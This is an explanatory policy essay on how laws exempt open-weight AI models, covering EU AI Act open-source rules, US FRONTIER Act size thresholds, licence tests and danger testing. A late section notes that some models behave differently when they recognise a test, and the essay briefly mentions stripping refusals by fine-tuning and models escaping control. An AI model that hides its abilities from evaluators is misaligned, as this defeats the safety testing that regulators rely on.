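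Congress could avoid both problems by letting the company keep its protection if it published a weaker version that passed. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) argues that small releases should be legally required. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers that set how openly a developer may share a model according to its demonstrated safety. Under a tiered rule, a company whose model failed might have to give vetted researchers access instead of publishing the weights. Either substitute would be safer than a forced release but would give customers less of the cheap, capable AI that the trade was supposed to provide.

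### Could the trade hide collusion?

Suppose three companies agree to hold back their next models for six months because of a biological risk. The risk may be real, but the delay also lets them keep charging for their current models without fear of being overtaken. Under the bill they would have to notify the Justice Department, but the notice would be confidential, so their customers could not check the reason for the delay.

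The Manhattan Institute argues that open releases would preserve competition below the frontier. A customer unhappy with the price of a closed model could switch to a slightly older open one. But if each open release is due a set time after the closed launch, the three companies could delay both by agreeing to launch later. Congress could keep them from postponing the open versions this way by setting calendar dates for those releases. Even then, each company would know from the public schedule when its rivals' open models were coming, which could make it easier for the companies to avoid competing directly.

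As an alternative, Felstead describes a statute that would require developers to pause when their models reached specified danger thresholds. Companies obeying such a law would not be conspiring, so they would not need an antitrust exemption, and Congress would not have to bargain with them over open weights. But he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon.

If Congress adopts the trade, it would make more sense to attach the release condition only to agreements to delay. Such agreements directly limit what customers can buy, and open models would partly make up for that. Sharing information about attacks does much less harm to competition, and the 2015 cybersecurity law allows it without requiring anything similar. Under a condition that covered both, a startup with a single closed model might have to give away its only product before it could safely warn a larger rival about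 a distillation attack.

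## Who qualifies for Europe's open-source and non-commercial exemptions?

The European Union already rewards companies for publishing model weights, as the Manhattan Institute proposes, but only on a small scale. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, exempts some publishers of open models from paperwork. It also excludes certain research projects, and its rules for models apply only to models supplied commercially. A developer may qualify under more than one of these provisions.

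The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model, such as a language model, can perform a wide range of tasks. It becomes part of a system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. A developer who posts a working chatbot, rather than only the weights, has published a system as well as a model.

### Research and non-commercial release

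The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current text. Article 2(6) excludes from the Act systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

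A company can generally rely on Article 2(8) while it develops a commercial product, but after release only Article 2(6) could exempt it, and an open model will have difficulty qualifying. If the licence lets anyone use the model for anything, a regulator can reasonably doubt that the model's sole purpose was research.

The duties for general-purpose models apply only to a developer who places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". Supplying a model for free can still be commercial. The European Commission confirms in its FAQ that an open-source release can count as placing a model on the market, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give uploading a model to a public repository as an example.

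Those guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, which does not normally treat occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists as commercial. The rules for models therefore probably don't apply at all to a volunteer who posts a single model, but this is less certain for a foundation that releases a new one every few months.

### Open-source systems

Article 2(12) takes AI systems with free and open-source licences out of the Act, except for:

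- high-risk systems, such as some of those used in border control and policing;
- systems that fall under the Act's list of banned practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring;
- systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots that must tell people they are talking to a machine.

Because of these exceptions, the exclusion in Article 2(12) mainly covers systems that would have almost no duties under the Act anyway. According to the European Commission, systems outside the excepted groups face no requirements, whatever their licence. When preparing the Act, the Commission estimated that such systems would make up 85 per cent of the total.

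It is also unclear which systems the open-source exemption covers. The meaning of "free and open-source AI system" is uncertain, according to a summary of a 2024 session at EOLE, a European event on open-source law. A chatbot might combine an openly licensed model with a proprietary interface, and the Act doesn't specify which parts must be open.

Article 25(4) gives people who write software tools clearer protection. It is one of four open-source provisions listed in Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*. A company that builds a high-risk system normally needs information and technical help from its suppliers. Recital 89, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act in the European Commission's online edition, explains that people who publish free tools and components do not owe this help to companies that use them. The protection doesn't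 cover general-purpose models.

### What the exemption for models lifts

The exemptions for publishers of general-purpose models are in Articles 53(2) and 54(6). The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that meets these criteria but can only do a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, doesn't count as general-purpose.

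The table shows which duties apply to an open model that meets the conditions for the exemption.

| Duty | Ordinary open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | lifted | applies |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | lifted | applies |
| Representative in the EU, for developers based elsewhere | lifted | applies |
| Copyright policy | applies | applies |
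| Public summary of training content | applies | applies |
| Cooperation with authorities | applies | applies |
| Safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | never applied | applies |

EU copyright law lets authors and publishers opt out of having their work copied for data mining. A developer's copyright policy must explain how the developer finds and respects these opt-outs. According to Recital 104, this duty and the training summary still apply to models released under a free licence because such a release doesn't necessarily reveal what data went into the model or how the developer complied with copyright law.

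A developer loses the exemption if its model presents systemic risk, meaning a risk specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market. The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that level. A developer that increases a model's training from 9 × 10^24 operations to 1.1 × 10^25 therefore takes on every duty in the right-hand column at once.

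The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training ends. It can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the Commission says that pointing to added safeguards generally isn't enough. That is sensible for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

### A free licence and free access

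To qualify for the exemption, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence, publish its weights and information about its architecture and use, and not monetise it. The law firm Freshfields calls the conditions in the Commission's guidelines "stringent" in *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, though they don't bind developers and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

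The licence must let people obtain, use, change and pass on the model without paying. It can require them to credit the developer or to share their own versions on the same terms. The developer may verify users' identities for safety reasons, provided it doesn't unfairly discriminate between them, for instance by country of origin. A licence fails if it:

- allows only research or other non-commercial use;
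- forbids people to redistribute the model;
- requires an additional licence above a certain number of users;
- requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

The guidelines allow a developer to forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly target particular users. The Open Source Initiative requires licences to permit any use, so it would reject a licence with such a restriction.

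The Commission interprets monetisation broadly. A developer does not qualify for the open-source exemption if customers must buy support before they can use the model, if academics get it free while businesses pay, or if it is available only on the developer's own website and visitors must pay or view advertisements. Requiring personal data also counts as monetisation, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially.

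Optional support, paid extensions and premium versions with advanced features don't count as monetisation as long as the model itself remains freely available. Sales between microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets, don't count either.

To pass these tests, a developer must not charge for access to the model and must let others make money from it. This excludes many people who would describe their work as non-commercial. A researcher who gives a model away but forbids commercial use, because she doesn't want companies to profit from it, fails the licence test even though she earns nothing. A start-up that lets companies profit from its model and sells them optional advice passes both tests.

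The start-up's position is less secure than the guidelines suggest. Recital 103 denies the exemption to components that a developer monetises through "technical support or other services", and makes no exception for optional services. A court that followed this wording closely might deny the exemption to a start-up that the Commission would accept. The recital is more generous than the guidelines on personal data, since it also lets developers use the data to improve compatibility and interoperability.

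Finally, the published information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what people need to build it into a system. Exempt developers therefore still have to write documentation, though less than other developers do.

### Four developers

Suppose a university trains a language model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and releases it under a free licence. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments the model trains on. Training on 2 trillion tokens would take about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, so the model would probably not be general-purpose in the Act's sense. Training on 3 trillion would take about 1.26 × 10^23, just above the threshold.

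The Commission raised the threshold from its original proposal because the models just below the new threshold came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it thought those models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. A 2025 guide on Hugging Face, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, describes the relief for research models as "full or partial".

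If the university's model is above the threshold, a research-only licence would support an argument that the model falls under Article 2(6) and outside the Act entirely. But if a regulator disagreed, the university would not qualify for the open-source exemption either. A free licence is safer, though the university would still need a copyright policy and a training summary unless it could show that its release was not commercial.

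The start-up in the second case publishes its weights under a free licence and charges customers to run the model on its servers. It qualifies because anyone can download the weights and run them elsewhere. It would stop qualifying if it released the weights only to paying customers, or made people register to download them and then used their addresses for marketing. If it also sells an improved version and keeps those weights private, it should document that version in full, because the exemption in Article 53(2) applies only to models with public weights.

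In the third case, a company lets most people use its model freely but requires very large businesses to get a separate licence. Meta's Llama licences, which set the limit at 700 million monthly users, are the best-known example. Hardly any company has that many users, but under the guidelines any such cap disqualifies the model from the exemption. The developer must therefore write both sets of documentation and, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative.

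The four volunteers who fine-tune a model to write up doctors' notes are in the strongest position. The Commission considers people who modify somebody else's model to be providers of a new one only if they significantly change the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Training compute is proportional to the size of the model and the amount of data. If the volunteers retrain the whole model, they will exceed the compute threshold only if they use more than a third as much text as the original developer. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, they would need more than 5 trillion. They might use 50 million, which is 100,000 times less.

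Sometimes only the original developer knows how much compute was used to train a model, and an exempt open developer doesn't have to document the figure. If the volunteers can't estimate it either, the threshold becomes a third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary model, or a third of 10^25 for one with systemic risk. Fine-tuning a model of 8 billion parameters on 50 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^18 operations, so the volunteers are far below both thresholds. Even if they exceeded the threshold, they would only have to document their own changes and the data they added.

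Their position changes if they add an interface and publish a complete application. Article 2(12) would exclude the application from the Act unless it was high-risk or had transparency duties. Whether medical software is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. Under the transparency duties, systems that generate text must normally mark it as artificial in a machine-readable form, unless they only help with standard editing. An application that tidies a doctor's own notes might fit that exception, but one that drafts the notes from a recording probably would not.

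An outsider who removes a model's refusals also stays below the Commission's one-third threshold. The Commission chose that threshold partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a larger modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the developer of an open model with systemic risk should foresee smaller modifications, including the removal of the model's safeguards.

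When several people build a model together from scratch, the European Commission usually treats the project's coordinator as the provider. The site that hosts the model is not the provider.

### Two laws that turn on commercial activity

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, from phones to applications. Manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). An application built around a model is clearly a type of product the law covers. It is less clear whether the law covers model weights released on their own, because it defines software as computer code.

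The European Commission explains that, under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), supplying open-source software is not a commercial activity if the manufacturer doesn't monetise it. People who contribute code to somebody else's project have no duties under the act. The Commission published guidance on the act in July 2026. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that a project becomes commercial if it sells software, offers a paid enterprise edition or uses the software to make money from other services. Accepting donations without seeking a profit doesn't make a project commercial.

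Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* summarises an earlier draft of the guidance, which linked responsibility to whoever publishes and controls a project. A volunteer would not be responsible merely for having permission to change the code. This is clearer than the AI Act's approach to joint projects, where the Commission has to decide case by case whether the coordinator or the whole group is the provider.

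The Cyber Resilience Act also defines a role that the AI Act lacks, the open-source software steward. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* describes a steward as an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that systematically supports open-source software intended for commercial use. A foundation that maintains a widely used program is a typical example. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some vulnerabilities, but authorities can't fine them. Manufacturers of commercial open-source products that the law classes as important can use a simpler procedure to prove that they comply, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*.

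The new Product Liability Directive governs no-fault claims for harm from defective products. The text reproduced by Lexaris treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, the directive also makes defects easier to prove and requires defendants to disclose more evidence.

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market from that day. In June, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only about a third of member states had published draft laws. If a country is late, victims generally can't rely on the directive against a private company until the national law exists.

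The EU's Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied on a non-commercial basis, although IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) warns that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. If volunteers release a free model and a company builds it into a product that it sells to a clinic, an injured patient can claim against the company but not the volunteers, so most patients will have somebody to sue. If the clinic downloads the model directly, the patient has no product liability claim against the volunteers and would have to show that the clinic or its doctors were at fault.

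The table applies all three laws to the four developers. It assumes that the university and the volunteers earn nothing from their models and that the law treats weights as software.

| Developer | AI Act exemption for open models | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| University with a free licence | qualifies | not covered | not liable |
| Start-up selling optional hosting | qualifies | covered if it sells a paid edition, unclear for hosting alone | liable for the hosted service, unclear for the free weights |
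| Company with a cap on users | does not qualify | probably covered | probably liable |
| Volunteers who fine-tune | not needed, as they are not providers | not covered | not liable |

The start-up needs to take the most care. Under the AI Act, it can sell a premium edition without losing the exemption for its free model, but that sale makes it a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act. It can't use the Commission's guidelines on monetisation to defend itself in a product liability case, because they apply only to the AI Act.

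### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left Articles 53(2) and 54(6) unchanged. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the amendments did not suspend or delay any duties for general-purpose models.

The changes affected open-source systems more. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists a postponement of the high-risk rules, which now start in 2027 and 2028, and simpler documentation for smaller companies. It also lists a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) doesn't cover banned practices, so the ban applies to open-source systems. But much of this material comes from modified image models, which people often share as weights alone. Weights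 are not a system, so it's less clear whether the ban applies to the person who posted them.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its availability and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The limit is the higher of the two figures, so it is €15 million even for a start-up with a turnover of €1 million. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a start-up is unlikely to face anything close to that.

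The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects developers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose or present systemic risk, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. Mätzler's firm acts as a representative for such developers, so it stands to gain if they take these expectations seriously. An open developer that qualifies for the exemption can skip the documentation and the representative, but it should keep a record of why it qualifies. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowing and reports from companies that build on models, so a dissatisfied user could prompt an inquiry.

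Small projects are unlikely to be the first targets. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that officials prefer technical discussions with developers and expect to use their formal powers only if those discussions fail. Developers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

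### How much does the exemption relieve?

The French consultancy inno3 argues in *Open Source and AI* that the Act's exclusion of open AI is "largely formal", because developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The criticism has some force, since a developer who wants people to use its model will publish much of the documentation that the exemption makes optional anyway. The remaining duties are harder for a volunteer project, which may rely on a dataset that strangers collected from thousands of websites and would have to find out whether the owners of those sites had opted out of text and data mining.

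There is still a good case for keeping both duties. An author whose books were used to train a model has the same interest in knowing whether the developer charges for it or gives it away. If open models were exempt from the copyright rules, a company could leave questionable training to an open project and build its product on the result. The burden on small projects is also lighter than it looks, since most volunteers fine-tune existing models and have no duties as providers.

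The exemption shifts some work from the developers who publish models to the companies that build on them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer normally has to tell these companies where its training and testing data came from and how it selected the data. An exempt developer can leave this out. A firm choosing an open model for medical notes might therefore struggle to learn whether the data included patients like its own, and would have to run its own tests. If its product is high-risk, the firm will also have to meet the full requirements for such systems once they apply.

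The other main objection is that the Act's definition of openness leaves out training data. The legislators treated a freely licensed model as highly transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public, though they acknowledged in Recital 104 that such a release may reveal little about the data. A developer can therefore qualify while keeping its training data and training code secret, even though the Open Source Initiative would not call its model open source. A university that publishes its entire dataset gets no more relief than a company that publishes only the required summary.

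A stricter definition that required developers to publish their training data would exclude useful models whose developers have good reasons to withhold it. A hospital could not publish the patient records used to train a medical model, and many developers have no right to redistribute the books and articles they train on. The EU could follow the Open Source Initiative and accept a full description of the data instead, but that takes more work than writing the present summary, and volunteers would have to do it unpaid.

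A simpler change would be to exempt developers who publish their complete training data from the summary requirement. Authors would lose little if the developer or somebody else made the dataset searchable, because they could then look for their own work in it.

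## Should an exemption depend on money, licence, size or danger?

The European Union's exemption for open models depends on the licence, systemic risk and whether the developer monetises the model. American legislators have mostly relied on the size of the developer and its training runs, while the White House has reportedly exempted models because they are open. A government could also measure what each model can do and exempt those that can't do much harm.

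A good test would exempt people whose models carry little risk, be easy to apply, and be hard for a business to pass just by restructuring. Of the four tests, checking the licence is the easiest to apply but the least related to risk.

### Commercial purpose

Making a model free does not make it safer. Free models may do more harm than paid ones, since more people use them and there are no billing records to trace. The main argument for exempting non-commercial work is cost, because a volunteer earns nothing from the model that could pay for an auditor.

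Legislators who base an exemption on money must decide whether "commercial" means charging for the model or gaining any business advantage from it. Suppose a chip maker gives away a frontier model so that more people will buy chips to run it. The company would be exempt if "commercial" meant only charging, but not under the wider definition. The wider definition would also cover a student who publishes a model in the hope of a job offer, unless officials set a minimum level of advantage. Officials would also have to investigate motives, which is slow, and their findings would be easy to dispute.

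A developer's purpose can also change. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and set up a for-profit arm in 2019. If a charity publishes a model and later becomes a business, people will go on using the model it released while exempt from the duties.

### From research into business

A German case shows how exempt research can end up in commercial products. LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, publishes datasets for training AI. Its best-known dataset, LAION-5B, contains almost six billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. LAION downloaded the images and used software to check that the captions matched them. One of the images came from a picture agency whose terms of use banned automated downloading. The photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued LAION for copyright infringement.

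In September 2024, the Hamburg Regional Court ruled that LAION was covered by a German copyright exception that lets non-commercial research organisations copy works to analyse them by computer. The court held that building a dataset counted as research because people would later use it to gain knowledge, and that LAION's purpose was non-commercial because it gave the dataset away. Companies also used the dataset to train their products, but this did not change the court's decision.

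The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. It accepted an additional defence, a data-mining exception that businesses can also use unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form. The agency had written its ban in ordinary prose, which the court did not consider machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made the copy. The judges allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The dispute concerned LAION's copying, not whether a company may train a model on the images.

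Critics call this route from research to business "data laundering", a phrase the writer Andy Baio popularised in 2022. They object that a company can pay a non-profit or a university to collect material under a research exemption and then build a product on the result. Stability AI helped to fund LAION-5B, and its image generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained on LAION's data.

As a safeguard, German law denies the exception to a research organisation that works with a company that has both decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. The regional court found no proof that any company had such a position at LAION. But a sponsor can easily avoid the rule. If the dataset goes online for everyone on the same day, the sponsor has no preferential access, however much of the work it paid for.

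Problems other than copyright can also pass into products this way. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University confirmed more than 1,000 instances of child sexual abuse material among the images that LAION-5B linked to. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024. The researchers could check LAION-5B only because it was public, and companies rarely make their own training datasets public.

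Denying the exemption to anyone whose work ends up in a product would discourage a lot of useful work, because free contributors keep so little of the value they create. Suppose a volunteer gets $500 worth of enjoyment and reputation from cleaning up a medical dataset, and other people gain $50,000. A duty that costs $2,000 to meet would stop the volunteer, and the others would lose their $50,000. A firm that could sell the same dataset for $20,000 would still do the work and pay the $2,000.

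The economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated this difference for software in 2024. They put the cost of rewriting the most widely used open-source software at about $4 billion if it were done once, and $8.8 trillion if every firm that uses it had to write its own. The second figure overstates what free contributors add, since firms would share or buy software instead of each starting again. Even if it were a hundred times too high, the software would be worth about twenty times what it cost to write.

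A better response to laundering is to exempt the contributor but not the businesses that use the work. A company that downloads LAION's images to train a product makes its own copies and should have to justify them under the rules for businesses. The EU's product liability rules already do this when a company builds free software into something it sells. This works for duties that a company can carry out later, such as checking for copyright opt-outs or writing documentation. It doesn't work for a dangerous ability in published weights, because criminals can download the weights before any company builds a product.

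### Licence

An official can apply a licence test by reading the licence and checking that the weights are online. In August 2026 the Trump administration reportedly chose a version of this test for its voluntary review of the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy, who said the review would concentrate on the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and leave out open-source and open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open-weight models made by US companies, and reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

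No text has been published, so the administration's reasons are partly guesswork. According to Dahlkamp and colleagues, it wanted to limit security risks, but not with rules so heavy that the United States would lose the technology race with China. They also noted that open models did not yet match the best American ones. If that gap is the reason for the exemption, reviewers with limited time are right to start with the closed models. The exemption also suits the companies that asked for no "premature restrictions" in July's open letter.

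The exemption is harder to defend when an open model comes close to the frontier, because a release can't be undone. Amodei's testing proposal in July made no exception for open models. In cyber capabilities, the best open models were already only months behind the best closed ones. An exemption based on that gap should end when the gap closes, but a model's licence won't change when that happens.

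A company can also satisfy this test by publishing its weights, which nobody can reverse. Few companies would give away a leading product to escape a voluntary review. But if openness removed costly legal duties, a company whose model was selling poorly might be tempted to publish it. Since the exemption reportedly covers open-weight models as well as open-source ones, the company could attach a restrictive licence and still qualify.

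Because the review is voluntary, the exemption doesn't relieve open developers of any legal duty. It may even leave them worse off, since they miss a government check before a release they can't undo. The administration could offer them the review and let them decline it.

### Size

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the most detailed American example of a size test. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. They had published a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. That draft also covered matters such as AI literacy and international standards, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison with state laws.

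The July bill applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Its definitions make no exception for open or non-commercial models. To reach either of two higher levels, a developer must meet both revenue and spending conditions, which the bill measures over the previous 36 months and across the developer's affiliates. Each level also carries the duties of the levels below it.

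| Level | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | no minimum | publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending | publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly outside audit; register and pay a fee; report on risks from internal use |
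| Very large | revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending | pay a licensed independent body for continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months |

The yearly auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The independent body that assesses the largest developers must also judge whether the framework is good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend any frontier developer's model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

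Supporters defend the levels as a way to spare small companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, as saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". A supporter quoted in a release from Rep. Obernolte's office argued that tying coverage to large investments would let smaller innovators build new technology instead of dealing with red tape.

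The compute threshold of 10^26 operations works well for exempting volunteer projects. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so one chip would take about 69 million hours to reach the threshold. At $2 an hour, that costs nearly $140 million, which no volunteer project can afford. The threshold is also easy to apply and fairly hard to evade, because developers know how much computing they have paid for.

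Computing power is a less reliable guide to danger. A small model trained on data about viruses may be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements, and the bill covers only models designed for general use. Distillation can also transfer some of a large model's abilities to a smaller one. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 therefore covered models distilled from a frontier model if the cost of computing exceeded $5 million.

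The threshold will also become less accurate over time. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to consider improvements in training methods when they review the thresholds every two years, but allows them only to raise the figures. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 could be matched in 2028 by one that takes 5 × 10^25. The bill would not cover the newer model, and officials could not lower the threshold to include it.

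The revenue condition creates a different gap, because a company that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing stays at the lowest level, however much it spends. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. Under the June draft, a frontier developer with less than $50 million in annual revenue would have had no reporting duties. The July bill requires even companies without revenue to publish reports on their models.

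But those reports might contain little about safety. They must describe the risk assessments a developer carried out under its safety framework, but only large developers need a framework. A company at the lowest level could therefore publish little more than its model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Congress could fix this by dropping the revenue condition for large developers, because a company that spends $1 billion on AI can afford an audit.

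The affiliate rule is meant to stop a rich company from moving its models into a small subsidiary. But the definition covers only control "through an intermediary", so a subsidiary that its parent owns directly might not count. This is probably a drafting mistake that a few more words would correct.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same compute threshold but applies its heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company with $300 million in annual revenue that spends $500 million a year on AI would fall below California's revenue threshold but would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act.

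New York's RAISE Act would originally have covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, except accredited universities doing academic research. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed to use California's revenue threshold instead. This made the two states' laws more consistent, but it left companies without revenue below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties of this kind, and the Office of Rep. Trahan names both states' laws as targets.

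#### Publishing weights under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had been hosting a model would then have to publish another report when it released the weights. This is the opposite of the White House's approach, under which releasing the weights removes a duty.

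However, the report can appear on the same day as the weights, so the release can become permanent before anyone outside the company has read it. Publishing the report 30 days before the weights would give officials time to act. The delay for users would be short compared with the years that people may use the model.

The bill's wording may still change. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called for changes in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). In August the cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam was seeking a September committee session to amend the bill and wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed only the original text and showed the bill pending in the House Energy and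 Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Measured danger

Testing what a model can do is the most direct way to decide whether it needs regulating. Legislators would first have to define the danger, and could borrow the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make or release a weapon, committed a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The bill uses this definition to set what developers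 must do, but a legislature could use it to decide which developers have duties.

The definition also deals with marginal risk by excluding information that is publicly accessible "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer could not excuse its own model by showing that a rival's model gives the same answers, so risk could not rise gradually as each developer compared its model with the last release. Another clause weakens this protection because it counts help with weapons only if it is "not publicly available". A developer could argue that a rival's open model had already made that help public. Congress could prevent this by using the first wording in both clauses.

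The main drawback of basing an exemption on danger is cost, since a developer can't know whether it is exempt until someone has tested its model. As an invented example, suppose developers publish 1,000 models in a year, ten of which are dangerous, and a thorough test costs $200,000. Testing every model would cost $200 million. Testing only the 40 largest would cost $8 million, but might miss two of the dangerous ones. Giving the other 960 a $2,000 screening test would add about $1.9 million, plus the cost of thoroughly testing any that failed. The example shows why it makes sense to use size to decide how much testing a model needs.

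A developer can also get a low score by testing badly. It might ask only a few obvious questions, or report a model's refusal to answer as a lack of knowledge. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. For open weights, testers should therefore try to remove the safeguards and teach the model the dangerous skill. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to do as well as possible in biology and hacking before publishing the model in August 2025. It concluded that even the fine-tuned version did not reach the company's "High" danger level.

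A good test can become outdated because users find better ways to prompt old models and connect them to new tools. The same weights may be able to do more a year after release. If that happens, a regulator can put a hosted model back under full duties, but the only protection with an open model is to set the danger threshold low enough at the start to leave a margin.

### Who escapes each test?

Four developers show how much the choice of test matters:

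- A university group publishes a language model under a free licence. Training took 1.26 × 10^23 operations, about 800 times less than the FRONTIER Act's threshold.
- A company has spent $3 billion of its investors' money and trained a frontier model. It keeps the weights private and has no revenue yet.
- A chip maker with far more than $5 billion in revenue gives away the weights of a frontier model. It has spent $3 billion on AI development in three years.
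- A volunteer fine-tunes that model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and posts the result under a false name.

| Developer | Commercial purpose | Licence | Size, as in the FRONTIER Act | Measured danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group | exempt | exempt | exempt | exempt if tests find little danger |
| Company without revenue | exempt if only present sales count | covered | covered at the lowest level | covered if the model is dangerous |
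| Chip maker | exempt if only charges for the model count | exempt | covered as a large developer | covered if the model is dangerous |
| Volunteer | exempt | exempt | probably exempt | covered if the model is dangerous, but hard to find |

All four tests would probably exempt the university group, which is the right result for an ordinary language model. If the same group trained a specialised model for designing viruses, only the danger test would deny the exemption.

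The chip maker's case is the strongest argument against relying on a licence. The company can easily afford to test its model and can't withdraw the weights after release, yet a licence test would exempt it from every duty. The size test covers the company but may underestimate its size, because chip makers can use their own chips at cost and so train the same model for less than a company that has to buy or rent them. At $3 billion of spending, the chip maker would need a yearly audit but would avoid the continuing independent assessment, despite its enormous revenue. Officials could correct the underestimate by valuing the chips at market prices.

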